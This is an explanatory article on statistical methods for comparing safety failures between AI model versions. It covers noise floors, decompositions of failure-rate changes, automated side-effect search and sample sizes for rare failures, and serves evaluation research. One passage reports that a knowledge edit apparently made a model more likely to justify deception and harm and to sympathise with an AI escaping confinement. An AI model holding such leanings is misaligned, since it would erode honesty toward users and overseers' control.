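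- 180 prompts have a failure probability of one third in both versions, and the rest never fail. The expected counts are 180 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 40 new failures, 40 repaired ones and 180 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 20 prompts that fail both times. The intervention did nothing.
- 20 prompts always fail in both versions, 40 always fail only before the intervention and 40 always fail only after it. Every flip is real.

One response per prompt from each version isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but adding a second run of the old version would be. About 80 prompts would flip between the old version's two runs in the first case, and none would in the second.

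In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured how many answers change for purely technical reasons. They tested two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on the same 2,400 questions. Both models choose one answer from a fixed list. The table shows how many answers changed, including changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues leave out.

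| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Different engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of 8 questions instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level routine for part of the calculation | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit compression | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit compression | 139 | 84 to 136 |

(llama.cpp and vLLM are engines, the programs that run a model. The ranges cover different number formats or engines.)

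These technical changes altered at most 0.92% of the answers, through small rounding differences that matter when two options are nearly tied. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 answers went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right and 134 changed from one wrong answer to another. Changing only the engine altered 156 answers, so most of these 1,000 changes probably came from the compression.

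A single repeat can underestimate the noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 4-bit vLLM version of the larger model three times, the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 answers. They recommend repeating the same build more than once and reporting the largest difference.

These figures come from one device and two closely related models, so other evaluators need to measure the noise in their own setups. The models also always chose their most likely answer, and a chatbot that samples words randomly will have many more flips.

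### Subtracting the noise

With two runs of each version, an evaluator can estimate how much of the flipping is real. For one prompt, the chance of a flip is

- p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) between the old version and the new one
- 2p(1 − p) between two runs of the old version
- 2p′(1 − p′) between two runs of the new version

For each prompt, subtracting the average of the two same-version flip rates from the flip rate between versions leaves (p′ − p)². The average excess flip rate over all prompts is therefore the mean squared change in failure probability. Suppose 8% of prompts flip between the versions, 6% between two runs of the old one and 5% between two runs of the new one. The excess is 8 − 5.5 = 2.5 percentage points. That could mean every prompt's failure probability moved by about 16 points, or that 2.5% of prompts went from never failing to always failing (or the reverse) and the rest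 didn't change.

Finding out which takes more responses per prompt. With m responses from each version, the estimated changes are always more spread out than the true ones:

variance of estimated changes = variance of true changes + average of [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)]/m

For example, take 300 prompts that all have a failure probability of 20% before and after an intervention. No prompt has changed, but the estimates suggest otherwise:

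| Responses per prompt from each version | Standard deviation of estimated changes | Prompts that seem at least 20 points worse | Prompts that seem at least 20 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 points | about 59 | about 59 |
| 50 | 8 points | about 3 | about 3 |

An evaluator who sampled ten responses and published a list of the prompts that got worse would be publishing pure noise.

The evaluator can also use the formula to remove the noise from the variance of the estimated changes. If p̂ is the observed share of failures for a prompt, p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance p(1 − p)/m. The evaluator calculates this for both versions, adds the two, averages the sums over the prompts and subtracts the result from the variance of the estimated changes. If that variance is 0.050 and the average noise is 0.032, the variance of the true changes is about 0.018,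 and the standard deviation falls from 22 percentage points to 13. With one response per prompt, m − 1 is zero and the correction is impossible. With few prompts, the corrected variance can be negative, in which case the evaluator has detected no spread beyond the noise.

The correction assumes that responses vary independently. It misses anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as a different engine, so a repeat run of the unchanged model is still necessary. If the changes between two runs of the old version are more spread out than the formula predicts, the evaluator should subtract the larger, observed spread. (Neither method covers the variation between training runs.)

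Subtracting the noise corrects the overall spread but does not show which prompts changed. The largest estimated changes are partly due to chance, so they are usually too large. An evaluator with 50 responses per prompt could use 25 to pick out the prompts that seem to have changed and the other 25 to measure how much they changed.

### When the two versions answered different prompts

Sometimes pairing isn't possible. A company may assign real users at random to the old or the new version, or an outside reader may have only the two published failure rates. The rates still limit how many prompts can have changed. If they are f before and f′ after, the share of new failures is

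- at least f′ − f (or zero, if that is negative), because repaired failures can't make up less than 0%
- at most the smaller of f′ and 1 − f, because a new failure must fail after the intervention and must have passed before it

In OpenAI's October 2025 update of ChatGPT, the failure rate on extremism prompts rose from 6.7% to 7.5%. Ignoring sampling noise, anywhere from 0.8% to 7.5% of those prompts could be new failures, a range too wide to be useful. On mental health prompts, the failure rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, so the update must have fixed failures on at least 65.3% of those prompts. OpenAI ran both versions on the same tests, so it could have removed the uncertainty about these responses by publishing how many prompts both versions failed, only the old version failed, only the new version failed, and neither failed.

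Severity scores allow a similar calculation. If a prompt scored at most s before and more than s + t after, its score rose by more than t. The share of prompts that rose by more than t is therefore at least

F_before(s) − F_after(s + t)

for any s, and the evaluator can use whichever s gives the largest value. In the example with 1,000 severity scores, taking s = 60 and t = 30 gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. At least 1% of prompts got worse by more than 30 points, whether or not their order changed.

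Randomized experiments can give stronger conclusions than such bounds might suggest, with proper allowance for chance. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, studied an experiment that assigned 164 teachers to a course on electric circuits and 69 to a control group. To test the claim that at most 50 of the 164 benefited, their method works as follows:

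1. Assume that the 50 trained teachers with the best results are the ones who benefited, and move them to the bottom of the ranking, as if they owed everything to the course.
2. Assume that the course did nothing for the other 114.
3. Add up the ranks of all the trained teachers and compare the sum with what random assignment would produce if the course had no effect.
4. If the sum is still improbably high, reject the claim, because even the assumptions most favorable to it don't fit the data.

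Repeating the test with larger numbers until it no longer rejects gives a minimum for the number who benefited. A similar procedure gives a minimum for the control group, and combining the two gives a minimum for all the teachers.

The minimum share of teachers who benefited depends on how much extra weight the test gives to the highest ranks. Four different weightings gave minimums of 21%, 34%, 50% and 52%, at 90% confidence. Trying all four and reporting only the best would be cheating, so Kim and colleagues combine them into one test that accounts for the search. That test found that at least 50% benefited. However, it assumes all the teachers were randomized together, when they were randomized separately at seven sites. Analyses that follow the actual design gave minimums of 31% and 34%, which are more credible.

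The same method with the signs reversed could show a model developer that an update made things worse for at least a certain share of users, even if the average improved, but it would not identify those users. When both versions can answer the same prompts, comparing their answers to those prompts is simpler and reveals much more.

### Looking for changes nobody listed in advance

All of these methods need a grader that knows what counts as a failure. An intervention can also change behavior that nobody thought to grade. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe an automated search for such changes:

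1. Group a large collection of prompts by topic, and have both versions answer them.
2. For each group, show a language model about 20 responses from each version and ask it to describe how they differ.
3. Give the description to a second language model, along with new responses from the same group. Without knowing which version wrote each response, it scores how well the response matches the description of one version or the other.
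4. Keep the description only if these scores separate the two versions better than chance, after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.
5. Have a language model summarize the patterns that recur across the surviving descriptions.

Testing each description on new responses is the most important step, because a language model asked to find a difference will nearly always come up with one.

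Pope and colleagues tested the search on known changes. They told a model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They tried 36 personas four times each, using only prompts unrelated to the persona. The search recovered the persona every time, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a description that matched it. The lowest rate was 10%, for a persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to play it. These tests show that the method can find broad changes, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find rare failures, because an instruction to adopt a persona affects a great many answers.

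They then examined three real interventions, using 135 groups of statements about personality and values, 50 groups of sentences to complete and 15 groups of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the average number of groups that produced a confirmed difference:

| Intervention | Values (of 135) | Sentences (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation: training Llama-3.1-8B on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
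| Knowledge editing: changing ten facts in Llama-3-8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning: removing knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

As expected, distillation made the model stay on topic and reason step by step. It also made the model reject harm more consistently and speak more favorably of human oversight. The model agreed with statements about narcissism about as often as before, but the style of its answers changed so much that the second language model could usually tell the versions apart.

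The knowledge edits had stranger side effects. One of the ten changed the answer to a question about where someone had lived to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterward, the model repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts. It also seemed more likely to justify deception and harm, although its results on a standard yes-or-no test changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. Unlearning did not change the model's stated values but made it more likely to complete sentences about real people and things with blanks, vague filler or errors.

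The most alarming of these findings are also among the weakest. Pope and colleagues measure each difference by the chance that the second model ranks a random pair of responses, one from each version, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The description of the edited model as answering like a psychological questionnaire scored 0.73 on prompts about neuroticism. The description of it as sympathetic to an AI escaping confinement scored only 0.58, and did no better than guessing on other topics. A confirmed description often combines several differences, and the test does not show that each part is true. The number of confirmed differences also depends on the choice of second model. After knowledge editing, it averaged 29 across the three prompt collections with one model, and 14 and 17 with two others.

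Rare failures are a harder problem. If 1% of the new version's responses are recognizably different and the rest are unchanged, even a perfect judge ranks a random pair correctly only

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505

of the time. By the planning formula in the paper, detecting that reliably would take about 80,000 judgments per description, even before correcting for the number of descriptions tested. Pope and colleagues used between 80 and 400, and they warn that the method may miss rare failures. Narrower groups of prompts would help, since a failure that affects 1% of all responses might affect half of those on one topic, where the figure would be 0.75. At about nine cents per description, searching many narrow groups is affordable, but somebody still has to include the right topic.

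## Splitting a change in the average into its parts

Sending the same prompts to both versions of a model keeps the comparison fair. When a company compares its live failure rate before and after an update, its users may have started asking about different things, so the rate can rise even though the model became safer. Demographers face the same problem with death rates. A town of retired people can have a higher death rate than a town of students even if its residents are healthier at every age.

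### Rate effect, composition effect and interaction

As before, let wₖ be category k's share of the prompts and rₖ its failure rate, so that the overall failure rate is Σ wₖrₖ. Let wₖ′ and rₖ′ be the same quantities after the intervention, and write the changes as Δwₖ = wₖ′ − wₖ and Δrₖ = rₖ′ − rₖ. Then

wₖ′rₖ′ = (wₖ + Δwₖ)(rₖ + Δrₖ) = wₖrₖ + wₖΔrₖ + rₖΔwₖ + ΔwₖΔrₖ

Subtracting wₖrₖ and adding up the categories splits the change in the failure rate into three parts:

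rate effect = Σ wₖΔrₖ

composition effect = Σ rₖΔwₖ

interaction = Σ ΔwₖΔrₖ

The rate effect is how much the average would have changed if only the model's behavior had changed. The composition effect is how much it would have changed if only the mix of prompts had changed. The interaction is the rest of the change, and it is positive when the categories that grew also tended to get worse.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published this kind of split in 1955. She also gave a version without an interaction, which uses the average of the old and new values as weights:

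change = Σ ½(wₖ + wₖ′)Δrₖ + Σ ½(rₖ + rₖ′)Δwₖ

This amounts to giving half of the interaction to each part.

In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a similar method for wage gaps, based on regression. If X̄ stands for the average characteristics of a group and β for how much each characteristic adds to the outcome, then

Ȳ′ − Ȳ = X̄′(β′ − β) + (X̄′ − X̄)β

Here X′(β′ − β) is the rate effect and (X̄′ − X̄)β is the composition effect. The formula also works for severity scores and for numerical characteristics such as the length of a conversation. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) applies it to American wages in 2000. Men in the data earned about 26% more than women, a gap of 0.233 on a logarithmic scale. Differences in characteristics such as work experience, valued at men's rates of pay, accounted for 0.197 of that gap. The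 remaining 0.036 was not statistically significant.

Many researchers call the whole family the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, object to the name because Kitagawa's method and Oaxaca-Blinder are identical only when the outcome is pass or fail, the characteristics are categories and the regression is linear. Most safety tests meet these conditions. Oaxaca and Sierminska also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only rates and shares, not individual records. A company could therefore publish each category's share of traffic and failure rate before and after an update, and outsiders could split the change in its live failure rate without seeing any conversations.

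### Every category safer, the total worse

Suppose an update makes a chatbot better at discussing health, and more people start using it for that:

| | Share before | Share after | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 70% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Health questions | 10% | 30% | 10% | 8% |

The chatbot fails less often in both categories, but the overall failure rate goes up:

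Before: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.90%

After: 0.70 × 0.005 + 0.30 × 0.08 = 2.75%

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The three parts explain the rise of 0.85 percentage points:

| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate effect | 0.90 × (−0.005) + 0.10 × (−0.02) | −0.65 |
| Composition effect | 0.01 × (−0.20) + 0.10 × 0.20 | +1.80 |
| Interaction | (−0.20) × (−0.005) + 0.20 × (−0.02) | −0.30 |

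The update would have lowered the failure rate by 0.65 points with the old mix of questions, but it lowers the rate by 0.95 points with the new mix because there are now more health questions, where it helps most. Averaging the two mixes, as Kitagawa does, gives 0.80 points. An evaluator who reports a rate effect has to say which mix it refers to.

### Measuring the combination that never happened

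The rate effect depends on how often the new version would have failed on the old mix of prompts. Developers can often measure this by replaying old conversations. For its July 2026 forecast, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol respond to the same conversations from GPT-5.5's live traffic. Since the mix was the same for both models, any difference between them was a rate effect.

Although the average mentioned earlier was nearly flat, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only changes OpenAI found significant, but it used a lenient 10% threshold and did not correct for the number of categories it tested, so either could be a fluke. On OpenAI's hard prompts, the score for sexual content barely moved (0.944 to 0.948). A category can contain very different prompts, and a model can change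 on some of them and not on others.

Williams and colleagues used replays to separate two causes of error in their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They first compared GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from GPT-5.2's period with its responses to conversations from its own period. The model and test setup were the same, so the difference measured the change in the mix of conversations. They then compared failure rates in the replays from GPT-5.4's own period with its live failure rates, which measured how far the test setup differed from the real product. The two errors sometimes offset each other in part. If the test setup had matched the real product perfectly, the change in the mix would have put the worst forecast off by a factor of only about 2.5.

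They also found that the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between models, although the categories with the largest variation showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so the mix of conversations does not explain all of the weekly variation. Still, someone who simply compares live failure rates before and after an update could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect.

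### OpenAI's August 2026 scores

When both versions answer the same test, every Δwₖ is zero, so only the rate effect is left, and category k contributes wₖΔrₖ to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an update that August, allows this calculation for several models. The update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI tested the models on eight categories of difficult real conversations, again scored by the share of responses graded "not unsafe".

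The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points. OpenAI published no averages, so the last row is calculated from its scores, with each category given a weight of one eighth.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May to June | June GPT-5.5 Instant to Luna | June GPT-5.5 Instant to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, violent | +1.2 | +0.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
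| Illicit, non-violent | +2.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Extremism | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Hate | 0 | −3.5 | 0 | +1.7 |
| Self-harm | −0.2 | +6.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gore | −20.8 | +3.0 | +3.8* | −6.2* |
| Sexual content | −5.2 | −1.9 | +0.4 | −5.6* |
| Sexual content about minors | −4.3 | −5.2 | +2.7 | −1.7 |
| Unweighted average | −3.6 | −0.04 | +0.5 | −2.0 |

(An asterisk marks a difference that OpenAI found statistically significant. It reported significance only for the comparisons in the last two columns.)

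From GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, the average across the eight categories fell 3.6 points, from 0.900 to 0.864. Gore fell from 0.812 to 0.604, which contributed 20.8/8 = 2.6 points, or 72% of the decline. The other seven categories fell by 1.1 points on average. OpenAI's gore category covers gratuitously graphic content and excludes help with real violence, so most of the decline came from one of the less dangerous kinds of failure. Many people would worry more about the 4.3-point drop for sexual content about minors, which accounts for 15% of the decline.

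The average score hardly changed between the May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. The self-harm score improved by 6.2 points, the score for sexual content about minors worsened by 5.2 points, and changes in the other categories almost exactly offset the difference. These real scores show the cancellation described at the start, although some of the changes may be noise.

The average rose by 0.488 points from the June version to Luna. Gore improved by 3.8 points and extremism worsened by 1.8. The improvement in gore contributed 0.475 points, or 97% of the rise in the average. Sexual content about minors contributed another 69%, and declines in other categories offset the excess over 100%. When categories move in opposite directions, contributions in points are easier to understand than percentages of the total change.

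The extremism result probably comes from a single response. Every extremism score in the July and August tables equals a whole number of responses out of 53. One response out of 53 is 1.9 points, and with equal weights it moves the average by 0.24. Two more failures on extremism would have cancelled nearly all of Luna's improvement. The small number of prompts would also explain why Sol's 3.7-point drop in extremism, a difference of two responses, was not significant.

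Gore and sexual content account for 1.5 points of the 2.0-point drop in Sol's average. OpenAI tests the models without the product's other safeguards, which include an extra measure against graphic erotic content. Users may therefore see less of this decline than the scores suggest.

### A self-harm score that fell in only one setting

A table of categories can't explain one result in the same document. In another set of tests, simulated users hold long, adversarial conversations with the model, and what they write depends on its earlier answers. The self-harm score in these tests fell from 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.901 for Sol, so the failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI found the difference statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model on real users. The self-harm score also hardly changed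 on the fixed conversations in the table above.

OpenAI says that it will investigate the discrepancy. Several explanations would fit the published results:

- The new failures may occur in adversarial conversations that real users rarely have. They would then have almost no weight in live traffic.
- Failures may have increased in live use too, but by too little for the online test to detect. If failures on the estimated 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a sample of 100,000 messages would contain about five failures instead of two.
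- The live product has safeguards that may stop the additional failures. OpenAI leaves these out of its standard tests and may have left them out of the simulated conversations as well.
- Because the simulated users react to the model, the two versions did not face the same conversations. Part of the change could be a composition effect inside the test.
- The score had jumped from 0.852 to 0.967 between the May and June versions. If June's improvement was specific to this kind of test, a later model could lose it without getting worse in ordinary use.
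- The online and offline measurements may differ in other ways. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, for example, while some users choose a higher one.

OpenAI found earlier that hard prompts predict the direction of live changes little better than chance, but that comparison did not include simulated users, so it doesn't settle the question. It would help to know how many self-harm conversations the online test contained, and to rerun the simulated conversations with the product's safeguards on to see how many of the failures they stop.

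### Reweighting for quantiles

A quantile is not a weighted sum of category quantiles, so Kitagawa's formula doesn't apply to it. John DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux solved this in 1996 by reweighting the data. The idea is to give the old conversations new weights, so that as a group they resemble the new ones, and then recalculate the quantile. As Fortin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has these steps (adapted here to a model update):

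1. Pool the conversations from before and after the update. For each one, record characteristics X that do not depend on the model's response, such as the topic, the language and the length of the user's message.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from X whether a conversation comes from after the update.
3. Give each old conversation the weight

   ψ(X) = [Pr(after | X)/Pr(after)] / [Pr(before | X)/Pr(before)]

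4. Calculate the q-quantile of the old severity scores with these weights, and call it Q_mix(q). It estimates what the quantile would have been with the old behavior and the new mix.
5. Split the quantile effect into two parts:

   composition effect = Q_mix(q) − Q_before(q)

   rate effect = Q_after(q) − Q_mix(q)

If X is just a category, the weight is wₖ′/wₖ. In the chatbot example, each old health question would count three times and each everyday question 0.78 times.

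An example with the same shares shows how this affects a quantile. In it, severity scores for each type of question are spread evenly over a range. For everyday questions, the range is 0 to 20 before the update and 0 to 10 after it. For health questions, it is 0 to 100 before and 0 to 80 after.

| Behavior | Mix | 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 50.0 |
| Old | New | 83.3 |
| New | Old | 40.0 |
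| New | New | 66.7 |

The 0.95 quantile rises by 16.7, even though both categories got safer. Reweighting splits the increase into a composition effect of +33.3 and a rate effect of −16.7.

Fortin and colleagues recommend reweighting for any split into these two parts, even for an average, because it does not assume a linear relationship between the characteristics and the outcome. Reweighting also works for every other summary of a distribution. They used it to study how American men's wages changed between 1983–85 and 2003–05. Changes in the workforce explained much of the growth in the gap between the 0.90 and 0.10 quantiles. Changes in pay for similar workers mattered more for the growing gap between the top and the middle.

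Confidence intervals come from a bootstrap that repeats the whole procedure, including the logistic regression. Reweighting has two main weaknesses. If a kind of conversation hardly existed before the update, a few old conversations get very large weights, and if it did not exist at all, there is nothing to reweight. This often happens when an update adds a feature. The method also treats any change that X does not capture as a change in the model's behavior. If users begin to ask riskier health questions and X records only that the topic is health, the rate effect will make the model look worse than it is.

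### Which characteristics move a quantile

Reweighting gives one total for the contribution of the mix of conversations. An evaluator may also want to know how much of that total comes from each characteristic, such as whether a conversation is about health or how long it is. Ordinary quantile regression doesn't answer this, because it describes quantiles among conversations with the same characteristics, not across all conversations.

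Sergio Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux proposed a different regression in 2009. An influence function measures how much one extra observation would shift a statistic. "Recentering" it means adding the statistic itself, so that the average of the function equals the statistic. For the q-quantile Q, the recentered influence function of a score y is

RIF(y) = Q + [q − 1(y ≤ Q)] / f(Q)

where 1(y ≤ Q) is 1 if y is at most Q and 0 otherwise, and f(Q) is the density of scores at Q. A share q of the scores is at most Q, so the term in square brackets averages zero and RIF(y) averages Q. A regression of RIF(y) on the characteristics therefore splits the quantile just as an ordinary regression splits a mean. Course notes from MIT reduce the calculation to a few steps:

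1. Find the quantile Q and estimate the density f(Q).
2. Mark each response 1 if its score is above Q and 0 if it is not.
3. Regress the marks on the characteristics X.
4. Divide the coefficients by f(Q).

Characteristic k contributes (X̄ₖ′ − X̄ₖ)γₖ to the composition effect, where γₖ is its coefficient in the regression. Repeating the regression on the post-update data gives new coefficients γₖ′, and the characteristic contributes X̄ₖ′(γₖ′ − γₖ) to the rate effect.

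In the example, half of the old health questions and none of the everyday ones score above 50, so the coefficient for health in step 3 is 0.5. The density at 50 is 0.10 × 1/100 = 0.001, so γ is 0.5/0.001 = 500. If the share of health questions rises by 1 percentage point, the predicted increase in the quantile is 0.01 × 500 = 5. The true increase is 4.5, so the approximation is close. But for the actual rise of 20 points, the approximation predicts an increase of 100, which would put the quantile at 150 on a scale that ends at 100. The true composition effect is 33.3.

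The method is therefore reliable only for small changes in the mix. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2018), in *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions*, combine it with reweighting. Reweighting first splits the change into its two main parts, and the regressions then divide each part among the characteristics. An evaluator can estimate the approximation error by comparing the regression's total for the mix with the total from reweighting. The free R package ddecompose carries out both methods, according to RDocumentation.

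The density f(Q) is also hard to estimate well for rare, severe failures, because few scores lie near an extreme quantile. Every coefficient depends on this estimate. A coarse severity scale has no density at all. Splitting the threshold effect is simpler, because the share of responses above a given severity is an ordinary failure rate, so Kitagawa's formula applies to it directly. An evaluator can do this at each severity level, then convert the shares into quantiles if needed.

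### Order, reference groups and causes

The results of all these methods depend on the analyst's choices. In the quantile example, changing the mix first gives a rate effect of −16.7 and a composition effect of +33.3, while changing the behavior first gives −10 and +26.7. Both pairs are valid and add up to the same total. Fortin and colleagues say the choice depends on which hypothetical comparison is most meaningful. Measuring the rate effect on the old mix suits a developer who wants to know what an update would do for existing users. Measuring it on the new mix is more useful for judging whether today's users are safer than they would have been without the update.

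The order also matters when an evaluator reweights one characteristic at a time. If topic and language are related, this method usually attributes their shared effect on the average to whichever one the evaluator reweights first.

Regressions with categories usually leave one category out and measure the others against it, and the results can depend on which one is left out. In the wage data, differences in how industries pay men and women contributed −0.092 to the gap when the regression left out the sector that includes construction and transportation, but +0.014 when it left out education, health and public administration. The total was the same both times. A table that gives every category its own failure rate avoids this problem.

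A more basic limit is that splitting the change into parts does not show what caused it. In the chatbot example, more people asked about health because the update had made the chatbot better at it. The update therefore caused the composition effect of +1.80 points, which a developer who reports only the rate effect leaves out. To measure the update's full effect, the company would have to randomly assign users to the old or new version and let them ask whatever they like.

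The size of a contribution shows which part of the change to investigate, but it does not explain the change in behavior either. In the first tests of GPT-5.5, the score for hate was 0.868, compared with 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### When subgroup averages are not enough

Splitting an average by category assumes that the categories capture the important differences. *Can Variation in Subgroups' Average Treatment Effects Explain Treatment Effect Heterogeneity?* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2014) tested this assumption with Connecticut's Jobs First experiment. In the first seven quarters, before the time limit on benefits took effect, the program raised women's average earnings by a statistically insignificant $34 a quarter, but the quantile effects ranged from about −$300 to +$500.

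Their test asks whether averages for subgroups could have produced that range:

1. Calculate the program's average effect in each subgroup, such as women who had not finished high school.
2. Add that average to the earnings of every woman in the same subgroup of the control group.
3. Compare the quantile effects in this simulated data with the real ones.

If the program had affected everyone in a subgroup equally, the two sets of quantile effects would match, apart from chance. They were far apart, even when the average effect was allowed to vary by quarter. One reason was that more than half of the quarterly earnings in the control group were zero, and adding an average effect to a zero makes it nonzero. Bitler and colleagues then kept the zeros and adjusted their share to match the real data. This roughly reproduced the gains in the middle of the distribution, though they were too small,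 and it missed much of the losses at the top, a central prediction of economic theory.

Some subgroups worked better than others:

| Subgroup | Average effect on quarterly earnings |
|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | +$105 |
| Finished high school | +$42 |
| No earnings seven quarters before the experiment | +$157 |
| Low earnings seven quarters before | +$35 |
| High earnings seven quarters before | −$361 |

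The two education groups did not differ significantly, and neither did groups based on marital status or children. Grouping women by past earnings revealed the losses because past earnings predicted where a woman would be in the distribution. But even these groups failed the formal test. When Bitler and colleagues combined two characteristics, such as education and past earnings, 6 of the 15 combinations failed at the 5% level. The other nine are weak evidence that the subgroups were adequate, because the combinations required up to 63 tests on small groups, with a strict correction for the number of tests.

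This is a single experiment on earnings, but the same reasoning applies to tables of safety scores. Categories such as hate and self-harm group prompts by topic, much as women can be grouped by education. A topic can contain prompts that the model always handles safely and others on which it often fails, and an update may affect them differently. The average score in every category can then change only slightly even when the worst cases change a lot.

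Evaluators can run the same test on severity scores or per-prompt failure probabilities by adding each category's average change to the old scores and comparing the resulting quantiles with the real ones. They can also group prompts by how often the old version failed on them, the closest equivalent to past earnings, as long as they measure the change on fresh responses. Bitler and colleagues took a similar precaution by using earnings from seven quarters before the experiment, because many women were on welfare when it began and their most recent earnings were likely to be unusually low.

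## Comparing models on failures too rare for an ordinary test set

The methods described so far work only if the test produces failures to count. For the rarest and most serious failures, both versions of a model may pass every prompt, which shows only that neither version fails often.

### How many trials it takes

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

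(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 in 10,000. The AdvBench collection of harmful requests has 520 prompts, so a perfect score on it is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%.

Comparing two versions takes many more trials. Suppose the failure rate changes from p₁ to p₂, and the evaluator wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Each version then needs about

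n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

trials. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, this is

n = 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The two versions would produce about 24 and 47 failures. Detecting a change from 0.5% to 1%, also a doubling, requires the same numbers of failures but only 4,700 trials per version. If the old version has no failures, the difference is significant only if the new one has at least six in the same number of trials.

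Sending the same prompts to both versions sometimes reduces the number of prompts needed. If the new version fails on every prompt that the old one fails on, plus an equal number of others, about 78,000 prompts are enough. If the two versions fail on entirely different prompts, the comparison still requires 235,000.

Public test sets are far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight of them to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench would detect it 23% of the time, and the largest of the eight, a multiple-choice test with 2,100 questions, would detect it 59% of the time.

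All these figures assume independent trials. If a test consists of families of m similar prompts, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts give only about as much information as n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of n.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs for this correction. In Kaur's example, Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so the failure rate per response is unknown.

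### What a clean result can show

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the true failure rate is either p or half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

For 520 prompts and p = 1%, this is 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of 14. For p = 0.1%, it is 0.77, so an evaluator who started out thinking both rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

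| Suspected failure rate | Clean trials for a 95% upper bound at that rate | Clean trials to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A fixed budget therefore limits how much a test can show about rare failures. If the suspected failure rate p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 trials without a failure cannot even halve the odds that the rate is p rather than half of p. Kaur concludes that for failures this rare, companies should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Comparing p with zero instead would halve the number of trials required but make little difference to the conclusion.

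In Kaur's comparison, whether a clean result or a single failure is stronger evidence depends on p. When p is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one failure, but both favor the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five failures. When p is 0.1%, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, a larger shift than a clean result produces toward the lower rate. At still lower rates, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, and a clean result hardly changes them.

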